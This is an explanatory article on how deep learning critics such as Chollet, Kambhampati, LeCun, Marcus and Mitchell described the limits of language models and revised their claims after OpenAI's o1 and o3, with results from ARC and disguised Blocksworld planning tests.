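# How deep learning skeptics reframed their critiques after OpenAI's o1 and o3

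## Before September 2024: what the critics said language models could not do

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks, large webs of simple numerical units, on examples. Its best-known products are language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several prominent researchers accepted that these models were useful but argued that they could not reason, plan or handle problems unlike those in their training data. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, and in December 2024 it presented a stronger successor, o3. The new models did well on tests that the critics had said were out of reach. Some critics then called this a breakthrough, while others gave the new systems a separate name or said that the old limits remained. To judge those reactions, readers need to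 know what each critic had said before.

Five critics matter most here. François Chollet, then at Google, created Keras, a widely used deep learning library, and the ARC puzzle test. Subbarao Kambhampati studies automated planning at Arizona State University. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is one of the founders of modern deep learning. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines.

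"Skeptic" fits some of these critics only loosely, because the dispute was over how far the language models of the day could go. LeCun has spent his career building neural networks. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024) that scaling up deep learning would keep yielding results but would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human intelligence.

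### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token from that distribution, with likely tokens picked more often, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is autoregressive generation. LeCun explained it in much these terms to the podcaster Lex Fridman in early 2024, in a conversation that *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces in part. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product with one factor per token:

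P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Developers first set the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, by pretraining. They run the network on an enormous body of existing text and adjust the parameters until the predicted probabilities fit that text. Scaling up means pretraining with more parameters, text and computation.

Two of the critics relied heavily on the fact that each turn of the loop produces one token with one pass through the network, and a pass takes roughly the same computation whether the question is trivial or impossible. The computation per pass grows slowly as the text gets longer, but not with the difficulty of the question. LeCun put the total at the size of the network times the number of tokens in the answer. Unlike a person, a language model that answers in one word spends no longer on a hard question than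 on an easy one.

A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, loosens this constraint. Patel read Chollet a school-level problem from a standard benchmark. Of 30 students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to the answer, 11, in a single step, while one that writes out its working can put down 6, 10 and 3, then their sum, 19, and finally 30 − 19 = 11. Each number it writes becomes part of the input for the next step, and each extra token brings another pass of computation. Researchers at Google showed in January 2022 that prompting models to work this way raised their scores on such problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that the benefit was mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

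Early chains of thought were produced by prompting, whereas reasoning models are trained to produce them. OpenAI has never published its full recipe for o1, but the openly documented versions of the method use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer gives a pretrained language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and the program marks their final answers right or wrong. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Over many rounds, the chains tend to grow longer and to include checking, backtracking and second attempts, because text of that kind more often ends in a right answer. The trained model still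 writes one token at a time, as it did before.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input and has to build the matching output from scratch, including its height and width. The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, which now runs the test, gives a miniature example. Numbers stand for colours, 0 is the empty background, and a slash separates the upper row from the lower.

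| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Most people see at once that the one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, and answer 8 8 / 8 8. But a careless solver could infer the wrong rule even from this toy example. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three demonstrations, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" fits them all, yet it produces an empty grid on the test input. No demonstration contains the colour 8, so a solver cannot find the answer by looking up a stored pair. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with rules such as completing a symmetrical pattern, counting shapes and picking the most common one, or extending a line that bounces off obstacles.

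One wrong cell fails the grid, although a solver may try more than once (three times in the 2019 rules, twice in later ones). Chollet limited the knowledge the tasks require to what he called core knowledge: counting small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and that things can move towards a goal. He told Patel that any four- or five-year-old has it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two held-back sets of 100, one of which was introduced in mid-2024 and is used to test commercial models. The held-back sets matter because the public tasks are on the website GitHub, where much of the training data for language models comes from.

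Language models did badly on this test for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, while crude programs that tried successive combinations of grid operations had scored up to 50%. Chollet put ordinary people at about 85%. Patel objected that those people were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and might not be average. The gap was large either way, and it lasted until o3 scored above 75% in December 2024. By September 2026, reasoning models had nearly saturated the test, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

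It was unclear how much the low ARC scores meant, because nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, as Chollet conceded in his 2019 paper. He wrote that his claims about what solving ARC would mean "may well prove fully incorrect", and compared them to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's expectation in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to thinking in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an outside critique, raises the similar concern that a definition of intelligence tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring skill at those puzzles.

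### Chollet: fetching programs versus writing them

Behind the puzzles stands a definition. Chollet's 2019 paper equates intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring skill. In outline, the intelligence of a system is an average, over a range of tasks, of

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Here generalization difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from those the system has practised on, priors are what its builders put in, and experience is the relevant new information it has taken in since. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can raise skill by adding training data. A weakness of this view is that anyone who holds it can discount an impressive result by pointing to the size of the training set.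 Chollet designed ARC to deny himself that objection, using tasks for which training data was supposed to be no help.

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, from October 2023, described a language model as a database of millions of small programs, with the prompt as a query that retrieves one and runs it. One such program takes a poem as input and rewrites it in the style of Shakespeare. Because the database is continuous, a model can also blend neighbouring programs and so return more than was put in. Chollet put it more bluntly to Patel in June 2024, saying that models faced with a puzzle "fetch the appropriate program and apply it". People often quote the slogan "memorize, fetch, apply" as his view from before o1. It comes from his December 2024 analysis of o3, but it fairly summarizes his earlier position.

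Chollet's favourite illustration was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common in examples online, but failed at a shift of nine. A system that had grasped the general procedure would find nine no harder than three. Chollet distinguished between two abilities that people call reasoning. He granted that language models could recognise a known template and fill in new values, but said they were very poor at program synthesis, which means putting together a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones.

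Patel pushed back hard on this, citing Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary supplied in the prompt. Chollet replied that the model had probably reused a template from its training data. That may have been right, but one could say the same of almost any success, and Patel complained that the same skill was called learning in a child and memorisation in a machine. Chollet's better answer was ARC itself, where most solutions are a few lines of code and the puzzles need almost no knowledge. He argued that models should do well on it if they could synthesise even simple new programs.

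The alternative Chollet favoured goes back to the 2019 paper. A programmer writes a small language of grid operations (find the coloured cell, mirror, fill, and so on), and a search engine combines them until it finds a program that reproduces every demonstration. Such a search can learn a general rule from two or three examples, whereas a neural network needs a great many. But it suffers from combinatorial explosion, since 150 operations already give about 500 million sequences of four. Chollet proposed keeping explicit search as the outer structure and using a neural network to supply intuition about which operation to try next and whether a half-built program looked promising.

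Jack Cole, then the leader in the ARC competition, had scored about 35% with a small language model that he pretrained on millions of generated ARC-like tasks and then briefly retrained on the demonstrations of each test puzzle. Chollet said that the score fell to 1 or 2% without the second step. He was enthusiastic about that step and called it effectively a shallow form of program synthesis. So three months before o1, he already accepted that a system built from a language model could adapt to a new task, as long as it did more than run with frozen parameters.

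Patel also described to Chollet almost exactly the approach OpenAI was then pursuing. He said that people optimistic about language models thought it would be fairly straightforward to add deliberate thinking through reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning traces ending in correct answers. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question. His intuition was that deliberate reasoning, which he called System 2 in contrast to fast, intuitive System 1, was the hard part, and that nobody yet knew how to build it.

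Chollet was unusually specific about what would change his mind. In general, he wanted to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a truly novel task. Patel asked whether language models would be on track for AGI if one reached 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet doubted that one would, but answered "Quite possibly, yes." His condition was that the model's training must not have tried to anticipate the test, because someone who generated hundreds of millions of ARC-like tasks would cover so much of the space that a model could score highly from memory alone. He would allow the model to write and run code, and to have some training on core knowledge. He considered a solution that met this condition a huge milestone on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself.

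He stated these terms before any system met them, so he could fairly invoke them afterwards. The condition about training is the weak point, because outsiders can check it only if the developer discloses the training data.

### Kambhampati: approximate retrieval

Kambhampati reached a similar view from another field, automated planning, which studies programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its standard toy problem is Blocks World, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. A plan is correct only if each action is possible when its turn comes, so a program can check it.

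His group began testing GPT-3 on such problems in the summer of 2022. He interpreted the results in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and published a revised version as Kambhampati (2024), *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. He wrote that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild something like a stored record word by word from statistical patterns, rather than returning it exactly as a database does. This makes them inventive but also unreliable. He likened them to n-gram models, older systems that predict each word from the few before it, and considered the model behind the first ChatGPT to be roughly a 3,001-gram model.

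GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems, better than its predecessors. To test whether it was planning or remembering, the group renamed the actions and objects but kept the structure of the problems the same. Renaming makes no difference to ordinary planning software, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. Newer models showed the same pattern on PlanBench, the group's benchmark. Without a worked example to copy, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the original problems and none of the renamed ones. This is good evidence that the models relied at least in part on their memory of familiar words, though people also find a puzzle harder when its vocabulary is replaced with nonsense.

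Kambhampati thought that researchers who reported that language models could plan were confusing knowledge about plans with the ability to produce one that works. A model can list everything a wedding involves, and nobody tries to execute the list step by step. But a plan can fail when one action undoes what another needs. He also suspected that people steered the model unintentionally, by prompting it again until it happened to give an answer they already knew was right.

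*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, February 2024) makes the theoretical case that autoregressive language models cannot, by themselves, plan or verify their own answers. One of its arguments is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms will reply yes or no as quickly as it replies to anything else, even though no procedure can be sure of settling that question in any fixed time. The obvious objection is that a chain of thought gives the model more time. Kambhampati and his co-authors responded in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompts, or training on step-by-step data, change the nature of the original prompt or training. They also reported little success with such prompts on planning problems. The footnote is a weak reply because it leaves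 open whether the thesis would apply to a model with different training.

Their claim about self-checking had firmer experimental support. The group gave GPT-4 graph colouring problems, in which the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The model was no better at checking colourings than at finding them, and its results got worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again, because it rejected correct colourings. Kambhampati and colleagues inferred that models could not improve themselves by generating, criticising and learning from their own plans. But they made an exception for models trained on both correct answers and "corrections data", examples of mistakes being put right, which later became common in reasoning models' chains of thought.

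The paper recommends an "LLM-Modulo framework" instead of a language model working alone. The model proposes a plan, and external programs with guaranteed correctness test it and return their criticisms to the model for another try. The paper adds that plans that pass these tests would be better material for fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an external checker in a similar way, but only during training, not when the finished model answers. Kambhampati's categories of early 2024 did not clearly cover such a system.

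Kambhampati had also said in advance that if fine-tuning made a model better at planning problems, it would only turn planning into retrieval from memory, and would not show that the model could plan. Taken strictly, this rules out any improvement from training as evidence against his thesis, and nearly all improvement comes from training. The renaming test still offers a way to check the thesis. A model that solved problems disguised by renaming as well as it solved plain ones would be hard to describe as retrieving, and Kambhampati's group had itself relied on that test.

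### LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell

LeCun objected to how language models generate text. In the Fridman interview, he named four abilities that intelligent behaviour requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form. He concluded that autoregressive generation cannot produce reliable reasoning, partly because a model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token and partly because errors accumulate as it generates text.

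He also doubted that text holds enough information. The text used to train a large model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old, who has been awake for 16,000 hours, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* notes that some estimates of the optic nerve's capacity are ten times lower, and that the useful information it carries is probably lower still.

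LeCun predicted that within a few years many systems would be able to plan an answer before giving it, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. He expected them to search through abstract representations of possible answers, use a network to score how well each one fitted the question, and put the result into words only at the end. He wanted as little reinforcement learning as possible because it needs so many trials, but the reasoning models that arrived within the year relied on it.

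Marcus had argued since the late 1990s, most fully in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training examples and badly beyond it. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When asked to copy 1111, it tended to produce 1110. The part of the network responsible for the last digit had been trained only to output 0, and what the rest of the network learned about copying did not carry over to it. People shown the same examples infer "repeat the number" and apply it to any number. Marcus concluded that a mind needs symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything and operations that work whatever the variable holds. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

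Marcus extended the argument to modern systems in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), where he denied that making models bigger would bring genuine comprehension. But as training sets come to include most of what people have written, it gets harder to say in advance what lies "outside the training distribution", and a critic can be tempted to conclude that a task lay outside it because the model failed. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that by 2029 no AI would manage at least three of five tasks, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

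Mitchell made the most cautious claims of the five. She and her colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easy ARC-style puzzles. Each group of puzzles varies one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom", because a solver who has really grasped an idea should manage all its versions. In a November 2023 comparison, people solved 91% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 33%. Mitchell and her co-authors concluded that GPT-4 had not developed robust abstraction at a human level. This finding applies only to the models they tested and leaves open what a later model might do.

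### Which claims reached beyond pretraining

Reasoning models are still autoregressive, but they are trained differently. Most of the critics had said both that more pretraining would not produce reasoning and that no language model could reason. They could therefore welcome o1 without retracting the first claim, but they had to explain the second.

| Critic | Claims about scaled-up pretraining | Claims about any language model |
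|---|---|---|
| Chollet | More data and parameters add skill and leave the ability to handle novelty where it was | A network fitted to data generalises only locally, and going further takes program search |
| Kambhampati | The gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from better retrieval | Autoregressive models cannot plan or verify by themselves |
| LeCun | Text alone is too poor a source to teach a model about the physical world | Token-by-token generation cannot yield reliable reasoning or planning |
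| Marcus | Bigger models will not acquire genuine comprehension | Neural networks of any kind fail outside their training distribution unless they can manipulate symbols |
| Mitchell | GPT-4 lacks robust abstraction | None |

Several of these entries are less clear-cut than they look in a table. Chollet told Patel that language models were "intrinsically limited" because of what they are made of, and that broader generalisation required a different type of model. Yet in the same conversation he credited Cole's retrained language model with a kind of synthesis, and said he would like to see "an LLM-type model" pass ARC. Kambhampati's claim depends largely on the words "by themselves", which exclude outside help while the model is answering but do not address outside help during training. LeCun's claim was the hardest to reinterpret later, because he blamed the generating procedure itself,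 which o1 kept.

Part of the difficulty is that, until the summer of 2024, "language model" meant both a network that writes one token after another and a method of training it, mostly by pretraining on human text. The two had always gone together, so nobody had much reason to say which one they meant.

### Telling an update from a moved goalpost

Moving the goalposts means replacing a criterion after someone has met it, without admitting that the earlier claim failed. The charge is easy to make and often unfair, because people also replace criteria when they change their minds in response to evidence. In a 1970 essay on a closely related problem, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely drop a theory when a prediction fails. They protect a hard core of central ideas by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, and he thought they were right to do so, within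 limits. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where to look and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if its adjustments only explain facts that others have already established.

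Lakatos's account concerned whole scientific traditions and often needed decades of hindsight, so the following four questions adapt his distinction to individual critics over two years. The questions were written for this reference, and neither Lakatos nor any of the critics proposed them.

1. Could the earlier claim have failed? Chollet's could, since he named a test, a score and a condition on training. "Fine-tuning only converts planning into retrieval" could not, unless one reads it together with the renaming test.
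2. Does the critic say what failed? "I did not expect this, and my view that such models cannot adapt was wrong" is an admission. Announcing that the new system belongs to a different category, with no word about the old claim, is not.
3. Does the new distinction match a real difference in the system? A critic who separates reasoning models from earlier language models can point to the reinforcement learning and the long chains of thought. If the critic says instead that the new models search through many candidate answers, then somebody has to find out whether they do.
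4. Does the revised claim risk a new prediction? It should rule something out that a rival view would allow, and the critic should commit to it before the results are in.

A revision that passes on all four questions is a principled update. One that fails the second is a moved goalpost, even if it is otherwise sound, because moving the goalposts means changing a claim without admitting the error. Among critics who have admitted their error, the third and fourth questions separate good revisions from poor ones. A critic whose claim never covered the new systems has no error to admit, so the scope of each claim is important.

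Releasing a harder test is not wrong in itself. In June 2024, three months before OpenAI presented o1, Chollet told Patel that ARC had flaws, including tasks that were redundant or less novel than he had intended, and that he planned to release a second version later that year.

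## September 2024: o1 and the name "large reasoning model"

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models of the o1 series, in September 2024. For two years, Kambhampati's group had tested new language models on the same 600 planning problems from PlanBench, and scores had risen slowly. About a week after the release, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the new models' results. The larger model, o1-preview, far outscored every earlier one, and the paper put both new models in a category of their own, the large reasoning model, or LRM. This let the group keep saying that language models cannot plan while treating o1's success as evidence about a different kind of model. Whether that was fair depends on what o1 did and on what the new name implied.

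### Blocksworld and its disguise

The 600 problems involve three to five blocks. The robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one block from another, or stack one block on another. The hand must be empty to take a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

In one of the problems, a blue block sits on an orange block, and a red and a yellow block stand separately on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. A solver cannot begin by picking up the orange block, because the blue one is in the way. The shortest plan has four steps:

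| Step | Plain Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The right-hand column shows the same problem solved in "Mystery Blocksworld", the group's renamed version. Here "craves" means "is on top of", "harmony" means the hand is empty, and "province" means an object has nothing above it. The prompt gives all the rules in these words. For instance, a solver may feast b from c only if b craves c, b has province and there is harmony.

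The disguise is meant to separate planning from retrieval. The web contains a lot of text about stacking blocks, so a model could write "unstack, put down, pick up, stack" because those words often follow one another, but there is no such text in which succumbing follows feasting. A model that solves the Mystery version must have used the stated rules, at least in part. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model might be able to plan and still fail because of the unfamiliar vocabulary.

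To address that objection, the group added a key to the prompt that translated each odd word into Blocksworld terms. Language models translate well, so a model that could plan in the plain version should have been able to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 succeeded in only 10% of cases, compared with about 35% on plain Blocksworld. This suggests that it had trouble combining steps it could sometimes carry out separately.

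### How far o1 got

The best ordinary language model on plain Blocksworld was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which solved 376 of the 600 problems. The table compares the best ordinary model on each version with the two o1 models. No model was given a worked example first.

| Version | Best ordinary model | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 63% | 57% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.8% | 19% | 53% |
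| Mystery with random strings | 0% | not tested | 37% |

The smaller model, o1-mini, solved 115 of the Mystery problems, while Llama solved five. Plain Blocksworld scores alone would not have shown this advantage, because o1-mini did slightly worse than Llama on the plain problems.

The new version replaced each word with a random string, such as "kip9uw781pv62umn" for putting down a block, because the group had published the Mystery wording long before and o1 might have seen it in training. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the format of the prompt, so the whole drop from 53% to 37% cannot be attributed to leaked wording. The 37% is still the most important result for Kambhampati's thesis, because if o1 had only been retrieving familiar plans, it should have scored close to zero, as earlier models had. But a solver that relied on the rules alone would not have lost 45 points between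 the plain version and the Mystery one. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the earlier approximate retrievers, and the phrase seems about right on this evidence.

o1-preview's accuracy also fell on longer problems. It solved 26 of 110 undisguised problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. Most of the 26 needed fewer than 28 steps. The paper acknowledged a possible excuse: OpenAI seemed to have capped the amount of reasoning in this early release. The number of tokens o1-preview used per problem levelled off as the problems got harder.

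The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that contradicted the rest, for example that block c should be on d and d on c. OpenAI had launched o1 amid claims that it could recognise such cases. o1 explicitly identified 27 of the 100 problems as impossible. For 19 more it returned an empty plan with no explanation, and for the remaining 54 it produced a full plan that could not work. On problems that used random strings, o1-preview identified 16% of the impossible ones but also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible. Some of o1's wrong answers came with ingenious justifications. In one, it claimed that block a was on c because a was on b and b was on c.

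Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $3.69 with o1-mini and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Most of the o1 models' cost came from reasoning tokens, which OpenAI charged for but did not show to users. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved every problem in all three versions of Blocksworld on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the plain version.

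### Who called it a "large reasoning model"

The name "large reasoning model" seems to have come from Kambhampati's group, though it is obvious enough that somebody else may have used it earlier. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they were following OpenAI in separating o1 from language models, and that the label was "in keeping with OpenAI's own characterizations". They supported this with a footnote quoting the launch announcement, in which OpenAI introduced "a new series of reasoning models", claimed "a new level of AI capability", and said it was therefore "resetting the counter back to 1". The group apparently added "large", making the phrase a counterpart to "large language model".

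The paper relied on OpenAI for more than the name. Its abstract attributes to the company the claim that o1 was built to escape the normal limitations of autoregressive language models, making it a new kind of model. The sentences in the footnote don't mention autoregression. Kambhampati's own group had argued in February 2024 that autoregressive models cannot plan by themselves. OpenAI was marketing a product when it announced a new series, but by putting that product in a new class, the researchers were also saying that their findings about the old class need not apply to it.

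They had reasons for thinking o1 was different. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and disclosed little about how it worked, so the authors had to guess. They supposed that reinforcement learning had taught a version of GPT-4o which steps of reasoning were worth taking, and that o1 also tried out various continuations while answering, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo tries out moves in Go. They presented this as speculation, but they also wrote that the model looked "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models, a judgement based in large part on their guess that it tried out continuations.

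Seven months later the group was more guarded about the name. It could now study DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers had explained their method. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) wrote that such models are "sometimes called" large reasoning models. They granted that the extra training leaves a model with the same architecture as any other language model and changes only which text it is likely to produce. They also asked whether models like R1 could "legitimately be called LLMs".

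If they can, then the February 2024 claim covers them and their planning scores are evidence against it. Kambhampati and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They proposed that training with a verifier, a program that checks answers, gradually compiles reasoning into retrieval. Because the checking happens during training, the model then produces better first guesses. They left open whether the models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. This is a serious account of what the training does, but it can be made to fit almost any later improvement, as can Kambhampati's older remark that fine-tuning turns planning into memory.

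### Were guarantees and cost new demands?

At the end of their 2024 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues asked that evaluations of reasoning models consider efficiency, cost and guarantees as well as accuracy. This is a different complaint from "language models cannot plan", since a planner can be slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, as human planners are, and still be planning. The difference raises the question of whether the group held these standards before o1 or adopted them once the old complaint became harder to defend.

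The group was already concerned with guarantees before o1. It had designed its LLM-Modulo framework to provide them by having external programs check a language model's proposals. In tests from 2023, a language model in a loop with a verifier had solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems. The group had offered the verifier as a remedy for models that usually produced bad plans. After o1, it made the lack of a guarantee one of its main criticisms of a model that usually produced good plans, at least on short problems.

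Kambhampati's group acknowledged that cost was a new measure. They explained that the first version of PlanBench ignored efficiency because the time an ordinary model takes depends only on how much it writes, whatever the difficulty of the problem. With o1, time and price varied from problem to problem, so there was now something to measure. This is a good reason, but it is in tension with the group's earlier position. In February 2024, Kambhampati and his co-authors had treated constant computation per token as a sign that language models could not be reasoning. They then treated o1's varying effort mostly as an expense, when it should also have counted in the model's favour.

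The group was already judging models on longer problems before o1's release. In May 2024, it reported that chain-of-thought prompting broke down as problems grew, so o1's score of 26 out of 110 was a failure by the same standard. The test with impossible problems was new to this evaluation, but it addressed a claim made for o1 at its launch.

DeepSeek-R1 weakened the objection about price. It solved 97% of the plain problems and 43% of the Mystery ones, close to o1-preview on both. It cost $2.07 per hundred problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price and not much more than GPT-4's. R1 was still poor value compared with a free program that takes a quarter of a second.

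### The 2025 version: o1 with a verifier

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues expanded their evaluation in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The paper added scheduling problems, more language models and results for DeepSeek-R1. It kept the earlier wording about OpenAI's claim to have built a new kind of model.

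They made the complaint about cost more precise by comparing methods at equal cost. For the price of one o1 answer, a user can get many attempts from a cheaper model and select among them. In their case study, methods of this general kind did as well as o1 for the same money. This is a better argument than a table of prices because it addresses what the extra computation achieves. It also makes o1 look less like a different kind of system, since an ordinary language model could match it with enough attempts and a way to choose among them.

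They then put o1 into the LLM-Modulo loop. Accuracy rose further, and the combined system outputs only plans that pass the check. In their April 2025 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues therefore described reasoning models as "better generators", meaning that more of their guesses are right.

This is sound engineering advice, but it does less to settle whether the model can plan. A plan that passes on the first attempt was already correct before the verifier checked it. Similarly, someone who asks a colleague to check a timetable still drew it up themselves.

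### Language models against specialised planners

PlanBench's standard set was too easy to show how much later models had improved. Its largest problems have five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on much harder problems based on the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. They have since extended the study to models from 2026.

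They took eight kinds of problem from the competition's 2023 learning track, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and the routing of lorries and lifts. For each, they generated 45 new tasks so that no model could have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The language models received the formal rules, the task, two solved examples from other kinds of problem, and a list of common mistakes. They could not use tools, so they could not write a search program and run it. A validation program checked every plan. The specialised planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

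Corrêa and colleagues repeated the disguise test by replacing every name with a random string. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (2023 competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
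| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar won separate tracks of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both overall when the tasks used standard names, but not in every domain. It solved 44 of the sandwich-making tasks, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu and 31 for DecStar. In Rovers, where vehicles must be coordinated to collect samples, it solved only 16, while LAMA solved 34. The programs also ran on hardware that anyone could own, while the language models needed racks of specialised chips and used far more energy. The group's criticism of the models' efficiency therefore still holds, but its criticism of their ability no longer does.

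When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's small drop is remarkable given earlier results on this test. Strong models had gone from solving over half the problems to almost none on PlanBench's Mystery versions, and o1-preview had still lost nearly half its score.

However, Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it often worked out which puzzle lay under the random strings. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two others from their structure, and could then have drawn on what it knew about them. It never recognised the other four. If Gemini's performance had depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost a much larger share of tasks in those four. It lost seven out of 141 there, and seven out of 104 in the four it recognised. Recognition may have helped with particular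 tasks, but it cannot account for the overall result.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such experiments the opposite way. It accepts that reasoning models have closed much of the gap with conventional planners, but argues that because they do worse when the problems are disguised, their progress rests on knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. This is at least half plausible for R1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its performance, so the argument would have to give that loss more weight than the 94% that remained. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", and they are right by the test that Kambhampati's own group devised.

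The group's best available defence is its argument, made before this study appeared, that training had compiled the work of verifiers into the model. Gemini may well have learned to plan that way, but that does not mean it was retrieving when it solved a new task with hundreds of blocks.

Further evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the answer. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro very large Blocksworld problems, and also rewrote them as abstract graphs in which nodes move from one parent to another. The graph version hides the towers, so it gives no cue for familiar tricks such as "clear everything above the block you need". Gemini still found shortest plans for some large graph problems, although it began to fail earlier than in the ordinary version. When it succeeded,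 its reasoning grew linearly with the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per step, as one would expect if it were working through the moves one by one.

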